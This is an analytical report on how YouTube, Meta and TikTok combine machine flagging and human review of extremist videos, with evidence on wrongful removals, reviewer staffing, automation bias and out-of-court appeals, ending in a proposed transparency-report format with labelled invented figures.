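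| Power to disagree | Rejecting a flag takes more effort than confirming it, or counts against the reviewer |

Google gave the eSafety Commissioner details of its reviewers' numbers and languages, but did not say how long they spend on a video or whether they see the software's result. The nearest figure is from a July 2022 study covering all policies, in which YouTube took a median of about 4.4 hours to resolve user flags that it sent to a human reviewer. That time runs from the report to the decision, so most of it is presumably waiting.

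Even a reviewer who reaches the right decision may be unable to act on it. In 2026 a celebrity's self-harm livestream stayed on TikTok for about 15 minutes while viewers reported it thousands of times. According to LBC's *TikTok whistleblower warns AI moderation risks a 'generation’s mental health'*, a TikTok spokesperson said the company's software had flagged the stream within minutes and sent it to a human moderator, who got an error message when trying to take it down. The stream was not extremist content, but the same problem could keep a livestreamed attack online. The incident also counts in favour of automated removal, since the software was quick and the delay came at the human stage.

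### Who the reviewers are

At the end of 2023, YouTube had 3,455 people reviewing content in English and 9,813 doing what Google calls language-agnostic reviews. Three months later, the first group had fallen 6% to 3,243 and the second 5% to 9,322. Google told the eSafety Commissioner that people mostly do language-agnostic reviews when the decision doesn't depend on language, as with adult content, but also in some cases when YouTube can't identify a video's language.

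That second use matters for extremist videos because a reviewer who doesn't understand a sermon or voice-over can recognise an extremist group's flag or a beheading but can't apply most of the context exemption. YouTube could send such a video to a language-agnostic reviewer and truthfully count it as sent to human review. Google did not say how often this happens, or how many people review in any single language other than English, such as Arabic or Pashto.

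YouTube also has no team that works only on extremist content and no surge team for crises such as livestreamed attacks, although Google says it has "rapid response capabilities". Other services gave the regulator different answers.

| Service | Languages covered by contractors | Languages covered by employees | Team dedicated to extremist content |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 80 | English only | None |
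| Facebook and Instagram | 84 | 89 | 10 employees, 1 contractor |
| Reddit | 8 | 13 | 26 employees, 120 contractors |
| WhatsApp | 6 | None listed | 6 employees |
| Telegram | 47 | None listed | 4 employees |

A dedicated team may do policy work instead of reviewing content. The eleven people on Meta's team are policy experts who study extremist groups and help decide which ones the company's rules cover. Telegram counted only staff who might handle content or reports from Australia.

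The language counts are also less precise than they look. Google's 80 entries include both Portuguese and Brazilian Portuguese, both Amharic and "Ethiopian-Amharic", and one entry for "Indian Languages". Google listed Arabic once, whereas Meta's employees separately cover Gulf, Sudanese and Maghreb Arabic and the Arabic of the Levant, Egypt and Iraq. Meta also listed Bambara and Fula, which people speak in parts of the Sahel where jihadist groups are fighting, but Google listed neither.

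A reviewer can see a flagged item without being able to judge it well, and WhatsApp is the clearest example. It sends every machine detection of extremist material to a person, but its reviewers work in English, Spanish, Arabic, Urdu, Pashto and Farsi, and use translation tools for other languages. A reviewer checking a message in Somali therefore relies on a machine translation to decide whether the detection was correct. The eSafety Commissioner warned that relying on such tools can lose important nuance.

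Outside contractors employed all of Meta's content moderators, whose number fell by 11%, from 28,965 to 25,905, between March and December 2023. Meta's own global operations team, which checks the quality of reviews, writes protocols and manages the contractors, shrank much faster, from 3,159 people to 1,967. That left one operations employee for every thirteen contracted moderators, compared with one for every nine in March. The operations cut may matter more for the quality of each decision than the loss of moderators, because fewer people were left to notice when reviewers were getting a type of case wrong. Google had about 39,600 contracted moderators across all its services at both the start and the end of the regulator's period.

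A rough calculation suggests that YouTube has enough reviewers to watch every flagged extremist video in full. YouTube removed 365,112 videos for violent extremism in the last quarter of 2023. At an assumed average of ten minutes each, watching all of them would take about 61,000 hours. A reviewer who watches for five hours a day gets through roughly 315 hours in a quarter, so YouTube would need about 190 reviewers. If they also had to watch nine videos whose flags they rejected for every one they confirmed, it would need about 1,900. YouTube had more than 3,000 people reviewing in English alone, though they also enforce every other policy, and spare reviewers in one language can't cover a shortage in another. Still, if YouTube's reviewers are skimming extremist videos, it is probably because of how the company divides up the work.

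Newer figures for YouTube are hard to find. When the regulator later asked technology companies about child sexual abuse material, Google did not disclose how many trust and safety staff it had, according to eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts*.

### Accepting what the machine suggests

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have found it in aviation, monitoring tasks and medical diagnosis. People overlook problems that the system failed to flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. For a reviewer of flagged videos, the main danger is following wrong advice. Once the software has suggested that the archive's clip is propaganda, a reviewer with this bias gives the narrator too little weight.

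One randomised experiment in the report is fairly close to moderation work. Its 2,784 participants labelled items and were shown suggestions that the researchers presented as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The report gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so they can't be used to estimate how many mistaken flags a YouTube reviewer would let through.

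The finding about effort is still useful, because a platform controls how much effort it takes to disagree with a flag. If reviewers can confirm a flag with one click but have to choose a reason and write a note to reject it, they will defer to the software more often. Requiring the extra work for removal instead would push them towards leaving videos up.

Other research gives some reason to expect less bias among professional reviewers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when the participants were experts doing something close to their real job.

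YouTube's reviewers resemble both groups. They are trained, and applying the rules is their job, so they should do better than a crowdworker guessing about reoffending. But they may also have a long queue and little reason to take their time, the condition to which the survey attributes careless answers. Which resemblance matters more depends on targets and incentives that YouTube hasn't disclosed.

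*BiasX* (2023) tested whether explanations make moderators think more carefully. Crowdworkers acting as moderators judged whether 30 online posts were toxic, in some cases with a machine-written explanation of the prejudice a post implied. Median times ranged from 10.6 to 15 seconds a post, depending on the condition. These times don't transfer to video, because the posts were text and the moderators were amateurs. But a reviewer who spent 15 seconds on the archive's clip would see only an eighth of it and would not hear the narrator.

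YouTube said in 2020 that its reviewers clear millions of machine-flagged videos every quarter, which suggests that they don't simply defer to the flags. But that figure covers all policies, and reviewers who are sceptical of harassment flags could still defer to terrorism flags, because leaving up a real propaganda video would look much worse than removing a documentary.

YouTube could measure the bias directly. The simplest way is to split reviewers into two groups at random, hide the machine's verdict from one group and compare the results. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023), a short paper by three Google employees, describes this test for reviewers who can see an earlier reviewer's answer, but it also works when the earlier answer comes from a machine.

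If a company can't run that experiment, it can compare records from before and after a change, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose YouTube hides the software's verdict in one office and leaves it visible in another. Reviewers' rejection rate rises from 10% to 16% in the first office and from 11% to 13% in the second over the same months, perhaps because the uploads changed. The estimated effect of hiding the verdict is 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. This means that, in about four of every hundred reviews, the first office had been approving a flag it would have rejected without seeing the verdict. The estimate assumes that the two offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so a new war that affected uploads in only one office's languages would bias it.

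### When reviewers disagree with one another

Whether a video glorifies an armed group or reports on it is partly a matter of judgement, so two careful people can reach different answers. Yang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that allows for the agreement reviewers would reach by luck:

κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often pairs of reviewers agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree if they answered at random but gave each answer as often as they do now. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

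The correction makes a large difference when most videos in a queue get the same answer, as they would if the software's flags were usually right. In each of the following invented examples, reviewers agree on 91% of the videos.

| Share of answers that are "breaks the rules" | Agreement expected by chance | Actual agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 0.82 |
| 90% | 82% | 91% | 0.50 |
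| 95% | 90.5% | 91% | 0.05 |

A platform could truthfully report 91% agreement among its reviewers in all three cases, although in the last one they would agree almost as often by answering at random. If every reviewer approved every flag, agreement would be 100% and kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

Yang and colleagues tried the method on synthetic data in which three reviewers answered questions about whether 1,528 products were being marketed to suitable groups of people. Kappa for the four questions they listed was 0.65, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.09, with an overall value of 0.48. The data were artificial and about products, so these numbers don't measure how often YouTube's reviewers agree about extremism. The spread between questions is still relevant, because reviewers would probably agree easily on whether a listed group's emblem appears in a clip, and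 much less on whether the clip promotes the group. A single kappa for the whole extremism policy would average these questions together.

*Venire* (2024) describes a tool for people who moderate online communities. The paper cites earlier findings that moderators disagree with one another at "modest, but concerning rates", and notes that teams short of time usually leave each decision to one person, which hides the disagreement. The tool uses a model trained on moderation records to predict which cases would divide the team, and sends those to a panel. In the paper's study, this helped moderators resolve difficult cases with more confidence. More confident decisions aren't necessarily more accurate, and community moderators enforce their own groups' rules, which differ greatly from a policy on terrorism. But the approach would suit flagged extremist videos, since reviewers would spend extra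 time on difficult cases, such as a documentary, and very little on the tenth copy of a recruitment film.

### The people TikTok and Meta are replacing

Since late 2025, the largest reductions in human review have been at TikTok and Meta. TikTok laid off about 400 moderators in London in December 2025. In July 2026 it announced plans to cut about 300 jobs in Ireland (Moise, 2026, *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical*). It later said it would lay off all 250 of its moderators in Nashville and close the office. In November, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reported that dismissed workers were fighting back.

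TikTok says the Irish cuts are part of a global reorganisation that uses newer technology to make moderation more efficient, and that it will create hundreds of specialised jobs in Dublin. Extremist videos might get a better human check than before if those jobs go to people who handle the hardest material, but TikTok hasn't said that they will.

Former moderators describe errors that would matter for violent content. One told reporters that the software mistakes a hand making the shape of a gun for a real gun, and stains on a wall for blood, according to Moise. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok from 2022 to 2025, helped compare the software's decisions with those of human teams. She told LBC that the teams went over the results every week and that the software was improving, "but very slowly". Each time, the moderators said it wasn't ready. Ouazar lost her job in the London cuts and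 has reason to be critical, but she saw the comparison first-hand. TikTok could answer her by publishing the results.

Meta is replacing reviewers with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside contractors and, over the next few years, deploy more advanced AI wherever it consistently outperformed existing methods in tests. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) named Accenture as one of the contractors. The *Financial Times* later reported that language models had taken over about half of all requests for human moderation, and that Meta wanted that share to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarised the report, put the expected savings at billions of dollars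 a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason.

Meta's main evidence is a test in which its models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. If human reviewers made 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the models would make 87. Meta described the improvement as an average and did not give the reviewers' actual error rate or a separate result for terrorism. Its March announcement lists successes with scams, celebrity impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation, where judging a post seldom requires working out why someone shared footage of an atrocity.

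Other parts of Meta's case are stronger. The company says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. If no reviewer on shift understands the language of a video, a capable model could well judge it better than a person relying on the pictures. Meta also expects a faster response to unfolding events, which would help when altered versions of footage from a new attack are spreading.

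The work also harms reviewers. Meta lists "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the jobs it wants to hand to AI, and few people would insist that a person must watch the same execution repeatedly. Working conditions can make the job worse. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, recalls that critics called Sama, Meta's longtime moderation contractor in Africa, a "sweatshop" because of how it treated its poorly paid staff. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the blogger Charles Arthur, who says that people object when companies expose human moderators to trauma, but also object, over jobs and accountability, when companies use machines instead.

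This argument for automation is much stronger for copies than for new videos. An execution clip in a news report is also graphic, and a person's judgement is most useful there.

Some Meta employees think the change has gone badly. They told *The Guardian* in November 2026 that moderation now runs on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also reports their complaint that the tools handle nuance poorly, especially outside English, and remove legitimate posts. This seems to conflict with Meta's claim about languages, but both could be true if a model can process a language without detecting what a speaker implies. The same article cites a monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026.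 The recorded monthly rate rose about sixfold, but the group may have received more reports, and the count doesn't separate out takedowns for extremism or those decided by AI.

### Can the second reviewer be a machine?

Language models have also begun to reject flags, as human reviewers do. In May 2025, Meta said it was using them to remove posts from its review queues when it was "highly confident" that the posts broke no rules, according to WYSU (2025), a public radio station. Meta said this gives reviewers more time for posts that probably do break the rules.

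Screening of this kind changes what the published rates mean. Suppose software flags 1,000 videos, and reviewers see all of them and reject 460 of the flags. A language model then takes over the easiest 400 rejections. Reviewers now see 600 videos and reject 60 flags, so the review share falls from 100% to 60% and the reviewer rejection rate from 46% to 10%, even though the result for every video is the same. An outsider might conclude that the classifier had become far more accurate or that the reviewers had stopped thinking. If the model wrongly clears a recruitment video, the mistake won't appear in appeal figures, because nobody appeals against a video staying up.

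A second model is a useful check only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the classifier's. Suppose 100 flags are wrong, and the second model normally catches 80% of wrong flags. If its errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the platform still removes 20 innocent videos. But suppose 60 of the 100 are news reports showing a militia's emblem, and both models have learned to treat the emblem as promotion. The second model then catches none of those 60 and 32 of the other 40, so the platform removes 68 innocent videos.

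Meta's language models and its classifiers may make the same mistakes. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, published by heise, reports that Meta trained the language models on human reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals. If the classifiers were trained on the same reviewers' decisions, both could have learned the same errors. Language models are supposed to handle satire and changing slang better than older classifiers, though, so they should still catch some of the classifiers' errors. Human reviewers who all follow one rulebook share blind spots too, but a person can notice that a rule is giving an absurd result and complain to a supervisor, and reviewers sometimes disagree over a hard case. If a single model gives every borderline documentary the same answer, its decisions look consistent and there is no such warning.

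A language model may therefore provide a useful second check, and for some videos a better one than a hurried contractor could. But if the model's answer decides whether a video is removed, no person has judged the video, and the removal is automated however many models took part. If YouTube worked this way, its statement that "human review verifies" each flag would be false. Such a check also wouldn't satisfy the EU's duty of human oversight for platforms exposed to terrorist content.

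Companies may describe human involvement more loosely. Meta says that experts will "design, train, oversee, and evaluate" its systems, and that people will continue to play a key part in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals from users whose accounts it has disabled. Overseeing a system can mean rechecking one decision in every hundred. Careful rechecking may show a good deal about how often the model is wrong, but it leaves the other ninety-nine videos unreviewed.

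## What do outside checks show about wrong removals?

A platform that rechecks its own decisions also decides what counts as a mistake. Outsiders can judge a removal only if they can see the video, usually because somebody saved a copy before the platform removed it. The Syrian Archive, founded in 2014 to preserve evidence of crimes by all sides in Syria's war, saves such copies. It is now part of Mnemonic, a non-profit that runs a similar archive for Yemen.

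### The Syrian channels of 2017

In 2017 YouTube held about 4 million videos related to Syria, according to an estimate in the Benton Institute's *Erasing History*. Channels belonging to Syrian journalists and human rights groups began to disappear soon after YouTube introduced its machine-learning system that June.

Hadi al-Khatib, co-founder of the Syrian Archive, reviewed about 900 groups and individuals and found that some 180 channels connected with Syria had closed since June, The New Arab reported. The Benton Institute's page gives a figure of some 900 channels lost within a few days, which may be a mix-up with the number of groups and individuals he reviewed. Al-Khatib's lower count is safer to use because its source is clear.

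The removals included channels set up to expose extremists. One belonged to Raqa is Being Slaughtered Silently, an activist group that documented abuses by Islamic State. YouTube later restored it with the Syrian Archive's help, according to TRT World. WITNESS (2017), a human rights group that works with video, protested the removal of a channel that recorded violations in Syria. CNN's *YouTube and Syria* (2017) reported that Airwars, which tracks civilian harm from air strikes, lost a video with no graphic content. It also reported that YouTube suspended the account of Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative site Bellingcat, after flagging videos he had posted years earlier.

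YouTube admitted that "sometimes we make the wrong call" and said it acts quickly once somebody points out a mistake, according to ITPro's *YouTube wrongly removes Syria conflict videos* (2017). Working with the company, al-Khatib's group recovered about 20 channels containing about 400,000 videos. YouTube had yet to decide on about 150,000 more.

The count of 400,000 restored videos overstates the number of mistakes, because YouTube removes every video on a channel when it closes one. The 20 restored channels held about 20,000 videos each on average. If each channel was closed after three strikes, 60 wrong decisions would account for all 400,000 removals.

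Reviewers may have made those decisions. If YouTube was keeping its promise of human review in 2017, reviewers looked at footage from human rights groups and approved its removal. Otherwise, YouTube was skipping review nearly three years before it announced that it would.

Some wrong removals can't be corrected. Automated takedown software erased the channel of Al-Mutez Billah, a citizen journalist, in 2017, according to The Star's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021). Islamic State had executed him three years earlier for documenting the war in Syria, so he could not ask YouTube to restore it.

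### How much has gone, and why?

The Syrian Archive selects accounts that post human rights material and copies their posts to its own servers. Each month, a script checks whether every original is still online (Taipei Times, 2020). Because the group saves the videos before they disappear, its count of missing videos doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

Human Rights Watch's 2020 report *Video Unavailable* gives the archives' figures for that June. The organisation also revisited the Facebook, Twitter and YouTube posts it had cited as evidence of abuses in its reports since 2007.

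| Collection | Items | No longer online | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |
| Posts cited by Human Rights Watch | 5,396 | 619 | 11% |

None of these rows is a count of machine errors. The archives' script gets the same result whether YouTube removed a video or the uploader deleted it, and Human Rights Watch did not break down its 619 missing posts by cause. It asked Google about them but had received no answer when it published.

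Some of the missing videos may have broken the rules. An armed group's own film can be both propaganda and evidence. The coalition fighting Islamic State once asked Airwars for a deleted Islamic State video that showed civilian harm from a coalition strike. YouTube may have been right to remove the video under its policy, but investigators would have lost it if Airwars hadn't kept a copy.

It can be impossible to establish why even a single video was removed. In July 2019 Nick Waters, an investigator at Bellingcat, found unusually clear footage of a 2015 air strike in Yemen that had killed at least 55 civilians. The video had been on YouTube for several years, but by the day after he sent the link to a colleague, it was gone. Waters wondered whether their watching it had triggered an algorithm. An acquaintance who asked YouTube on his behalf would say only that the removal was "certainly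 not completely random". Mnemonic turned out to have a copy of the video.

The timing of the losses gives a little more evidence of automated removal. The share of the Syrian Archive's YouTube videos that had disappeared rose from 13% at the start of 2020 to 20% by June. The group told the Taipei Times that the rate had "roughly doubled", although those figures show a rise of about half. If the archive had stayed the same size, about 130,000 videos would have disappeared in under six months. The rise is consistent with YouTube's move in March to remove more videos without human review, but a monthly check can't show which of the missing videos YouTube's software removed.

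Restored posts are better evidence of mistakes, because the platform has reversed its decision. By 2020, Mnemonic had helped restore 650,357 pieces of content, including footage of attacks on hospitals and the use of chemical weapons. Human Rights Watch attributes the removals to social media companies in general, while TRT World describes the restored items as YouTube videos. Either way, the total is larger than the number of YouTube videos missing from the Syrian Archive's collection in June 2020. Restored videos count as online, so the 21% figure understates how many had disappeared at some point.

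The evidence that a machine was involved is strongest for 2017, when the closures came after YouTube introduced the new software and a news agency attributed the loss of Billah's channel to the software. Nobody outside YouTube knows what happened to most of the 361,061 videos.

### One mistake, copied many times

Closing a channel turns a few wrong decisions into thousands of removals. Hash-matching can do the same with a single wrong decision, as happened with a cartoon about the Colombian police.

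In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest, with three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, in January 2022, Meta removed the post because it matched an image in one of the company's Media Matching Service banks, which store material that reviewers have found to break the rules. After the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, took up the case, Meta conceded that the cartoon had never broken its rules and should not have been in the bank.

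By that time 215 users had appealed against removals of the cartoon, and 98% of them had won. Meta restored their posts but left the wrongly added image in the bank, so its software kept removing other copies.

The matching software had worked as intended, since the posts did contain an image that Meta had wrongly added to its bank of prohibited images. Human review of each match before removal might have helped, but only if reviewers were free to decide that an image in the bank didn't belong there.

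The number of appeals also gives little idea of how many posts Meta removed. If 6% of affected users appealed, about the rate for YouTube's extremism removals in 2023, Meta would have removed roughly 3,600 posts. The actual total could be much higher or lower.

A small error rate in the bank can produce a large error rate in removals. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 images and 10 of them are there by mistake, an error rate of 1%. Each correct entry matches 10 posts, but the 10 mistakes are popular cartoons and news pictures that match 1,000 posts each. The software then removes 9,900 posts correctly and 10,000 wrongly, so more than half of its removals are mistakes. Checking a random sample of entries would miss this problem. To find it, Meta would have to sample removals, or give more weight to the entries that match most often.

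The Board asked Meta to re-examine banked images when users often win appeals over them, to set a time limit for deleting those banked by mistake, and to publish error rates for each policy. It was particularly concerned that Meta did not measure the banks' accuracy by policy. Without those measurements, Meta couldn't tell whether matching was less accurate for extremist content than for nudity. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was testing a "hygiene sweep", which uses appeals to look for patterns in wrongful matches.

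Correcting a mistake at its source could restore far more content than individual appeals do. From January to March 2020, Facebook restored 22,900 pieces of what it classed as terrorist propaganda after appeals and 199,200 without any appeal, according to figures Human Rights Watch collected. The figures don't include the reasons for the restorations. But if Facebook had relied on appeals alone, about nine in ten of the restored posts would have stayed offline.

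### Taking a platform to an outside body

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the outside bodies that hear disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act. It began with a grant from the Oversight Board Trust and charges platforms a fee for each dispute it decides. Its staff judge whether a platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account, but the platform doesn't have to comply with their decision.

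Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of which it could consider, and made 10,285 decisions. In 72% of those decisions, the centre found for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. These defaults are evidence of poor cooperation but don't show that the platform was wrong. The centre examined the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

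The following figures exclude defaults. The totals for all policies are sums of the centre's figures for each platform.

| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed | Platform overruled | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, all policies | 591 | 306 | 52% |
| Removal, dangerous organisations and individuals | 36 | 22 | 61% |
| Content left up, all policies | 2,160 | 1,350 | 63% |
| Content left up, dangerous organisations and individuals | 21 | 9 | 43% |
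| Content left up, violence and crime | 183 | 138 | 75% |

Appeals Centre Europe overruled 22 of 36 removals in the dangerous organisations and individuals category, the closest one to violent extremism. Even if these cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%. The centre also doesn't record whether software or a person made the original decision. Its first *Transparency Report* (2025) describes how platforms mistakenly took down news reports "just for mentioning a terrorist organisation", although a context exemption exists to protect such reports.

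The 52% overturn rate for removals is easy to confuse with two other 52% figures. The centre made 52% of all its decisions by default, according to its first report, which covers November 2024 to August 2025. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) also gives a 52% overturn rate, but for closed cases at out-of-court bodies in the first half of 2025. Those bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. None of the three percentages is specific to extremist content or measures how often YouTube wrongly removes videos.

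Outside reviewers have examined hardly any of YouTube's removals. During the period of the first report, YouTube gave the centre no content, and the centre decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube. Thirteen of those decisions were defaults. In the other 16, the user wanted a video or comment taken down for hate speech, so the centre could view it through the user's link. A link to a removed video no longer shows the video, so the centre could not judge whether YouTube had removed anything wrongly.

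YouTube replied that it could not share users' data until the centre had the necessary privacy safeguards, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first pieces of content. But Facebook, Instagram and TikTok account for all 591 removal cases in the table. The centre has not published results from any reviews of YouTube removals.

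Suspended accounts get even less outside scrutiny. By March 2026, more than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts had fallen within the centre's scope, but it had received the content it needed for fewer than 150. It overruled the platform in about a third of those cases. Some platforms said they couldn't find the post that had led to the suspension.

### Who disputes a decision?

People choose which decisions to dispute, so a 52% overturn rate doesn't mean that platforms get half their removals wrong. Someone who knows that a removal was a mistake has more reason to spend time on a complaint than someone who knowingly posted propaganda.

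Let o be the share of disputed removals that the centre overturns, and let k be how many times more likely people are to dispute a wrong removal than a correct one. If the centre always decides correctly, the share of all removals that are wrong is o ÷ (o + k(1 − o)). With o at 52%, this gives:

| Likelihood of disputing a wrong removal compared with a correct one (k) | Share of all removals that are wrong |
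|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 52% |
| 10 times as likely | 9.8% |
| 100 times as likely | 1.1% |

For most content, k is probably well above 1. War footage could be an exception, because some of the people who filmed it are dead, in hiding or unaware that a European complaints body exists. Platforms also affect the result, because they failed to supply the content in about two thirds of the disputes over removals. If they were more willing to hand over posts that clearly broke the rules, the 52% would be too low even for disputed cases.

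The disputes are still good evidence that platforms make mistakes, and of the kinds they make. Independent reviewers looked at 36 removals under the dangerous organisations policies and found 22 of them wrong. Nobody can estimate from those cases how many of the millions of removals that no outsider has seen were wrong.

### Extremist videos left online

A platform that removed very little would avoid wrongful removals but leave propaganda and footage of attacks online. Disputes about content left up are some evidence that platforms also remove too little. In these disputes, the centre found that platforms should have removed 9 of the 21 posts it examined under the dangerous organisations policies and 138 of the 183 under the policies on violence and crime.

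Like the disputed removals, these cases are not a random sample. Civil society organisations search for posts they think break the rules and submit them in bulk. Three such groups, which focus on hate speech, submitted more than 1,000 of the cases the centre reviewed, and it agreed with them in 68% of those cases. Because these groups search deliberately, their results don't show what an ordinary viewer is likely to see.

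This part of the centre's figures includes 227 reviewed YouTube cases, and the centre ruled against YouTube in 121 of them. Hate speech accounts for 192 of the 227, and all other policies combined account for 35. The centre ruled against YouTube in 10 of those 35. Even if all 35 had been about violent extremism, they would be too few to show how well YouTube finds it.

Language seems to be one reason that harmful posts stay up. A Slovak group, digiQ, submitted posts attacking Roma, migrants and religious minorities, some of which incited violence. The centre ruled against the platform in 84% of the digiQ cases it reviewed. According to its report, most of the posts contained hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all. More careful review of machine flags wouldn't have caught the posts that the filters missed, because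 those posts weren't flagged and someone had to report them before they could be reviewed.

Platforms may not act even when a report succeeds. The centre sent them more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' cases and knows of only a handful that they carried out. Most of the posts it found to break the rules are still online.

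## What would a transparency report need to disclose?

Platforms are much better placed than outside bodies to measure how often they misjudge extremist content. A system that flags, queues and removes videos has to keep some record of each step, so a platform could produce most of the missing figures by counting those records. Only the error rate would take much new work, because people would have to re-review a sample of past decisions.

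### The smallest useful set

Six kinds of figures, all for extremist content alone, would answer most of the questions that the published reports leave open.

| What the platform counts | What readers can calculate from it |
|---|---|
| Machine flags, by detection method | How much of the work is copies; the denominator for the review share |
| Videos that software removed, and flags that it closed, by itself | The share of decisions that no person made |
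| Videos that a person reviewed, before and after the platform acted | The review share, and how much of it was prior human review |
| Flags that reviewers rejected | The reviewer rejection rate |
| Appeals and reversals | The appeal success rate, and the share of removals that anyone contested |
| Results of random re-checks | The audited error rate, and the likely number of mistakes that nobody appealed |

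The report needs to count each video once, under the method that flagged it first. A check by a language model should count as a software check, however good the model is. Videos removed because the platform closed a whole channel should have a separate total.

A platform could publish all of this without revealing its cut-offs or describing any individual video.

### A specimen report

All the numbers below are invented. They cover one quarter of machine-flagged extremist videos on an imaginary platform.

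| Invented figures | Exact match | Near match | Classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged the video | 30,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Software removed it, nobody reviewed it | 27,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| Software removed it, a person reviewed it later | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Software closed the flag and left it up | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A person reviewed it before any action | 2,000 | 6,000 | 46,000 | 54,000 |
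| Reviewers rejected the flag before any action | 100 | 900 | 17,000 | 18,000 |
| Reviewers rejected the flag after removal | 20 | 80 | 300 | 400 |
| Total removals | 29,900 | 9,100 | 33,000 | 72,000 |
| Appeals | 600 | 400 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Reversals on appeal | 24 | 36 | 260 | 320 |

Every flag has one of four outcomes, and the four rows add up to 100,000. Software removed 36,000 videos and reviewers confirmed another 36,000 (54,000 − 18,000), for a total of 72,000 removals.

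The platform also re-checks 7,300 randomly chosen removals, half made by software and half by reviewers. It finds that 255 of the software's removals and 110 of the reviewers' were wrong.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Review share | (54,000 + 4,000) ÷ 100,000 | 58% |
| Reviewer rejection rate | (18,000 + 400) ÷ 58,000 | 32% |
| Appeal success rate | 320 ÷ 4,000 | 8% |
| Audited error rate | 365 ÷ 7,300 | 5% |

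An error rate of 5% means about 3,600 wrong removals. Appeals reversed 320 of them and later review reversed another 400, so roughly 2,900 legitimate videos are still offline.

The breakdown by type of flag matters as much as the totals. In review before any action, people rejected 5% of exact matches, 15% of near matches and 37% of classifier flags. With figures like these, a platform could reasonably justify skipping review for exact copies, but not for new material flagged by a classifier. YouTube's actual policy of not reviewing duplicates rests on this kind of argument, but YouTube has never published the numbers that would support it.

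Some of these figures also help readers avoid misreading others. If the platform's reviewers began approving every flag, their rejection rate would fall to zero, which might look like an improvement in the software. But a re-check would find that about a third of the approved removals were wrong, up from 3%.

### How many decisions to re-check

The size of the sample depends on how precise the answer has to be. The usual formula is:

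n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here n is the number of decisions to re-check, p is the error rate the platform expects, e is the margin of error it will accept, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an error rate near 5% and a margin of half a percentage point:

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 7,300

The imaginary platform could therefore report an error rate between 4.5% and 5.5%. If it repeated the sampling many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate. Accepting a margin of one percentage point would cut the sample to about 1,800, because doubling the margin divides the required sample size by four.

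The number of removals hardly affects the sample size needed. A platform with 72,000 removals would need about 6,600 re-checks, and one with ten million would need only about 7,300. Splitting the sample widens the margins of error. In the specimen, the error rate is 7.0% for software, give or take 0.8 points, and 3.0% for reviewers, give or take 0.6, but the gap is still much too large to be chance.

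Random sampling gives every removal the same chance of selection. An outside auditor should preferably draw the sample, and the platform has to keep removed videos long enough for someone to watch them again.

Companies often object to the cost of new reporting. If each video takes ten minutes to re-check, as assumed earlier for YouTube, 7,300 videos would take about 1,200 hours, or a quarter's work for four reviewers. A small service with 500 extremist removals could re-check all of them.

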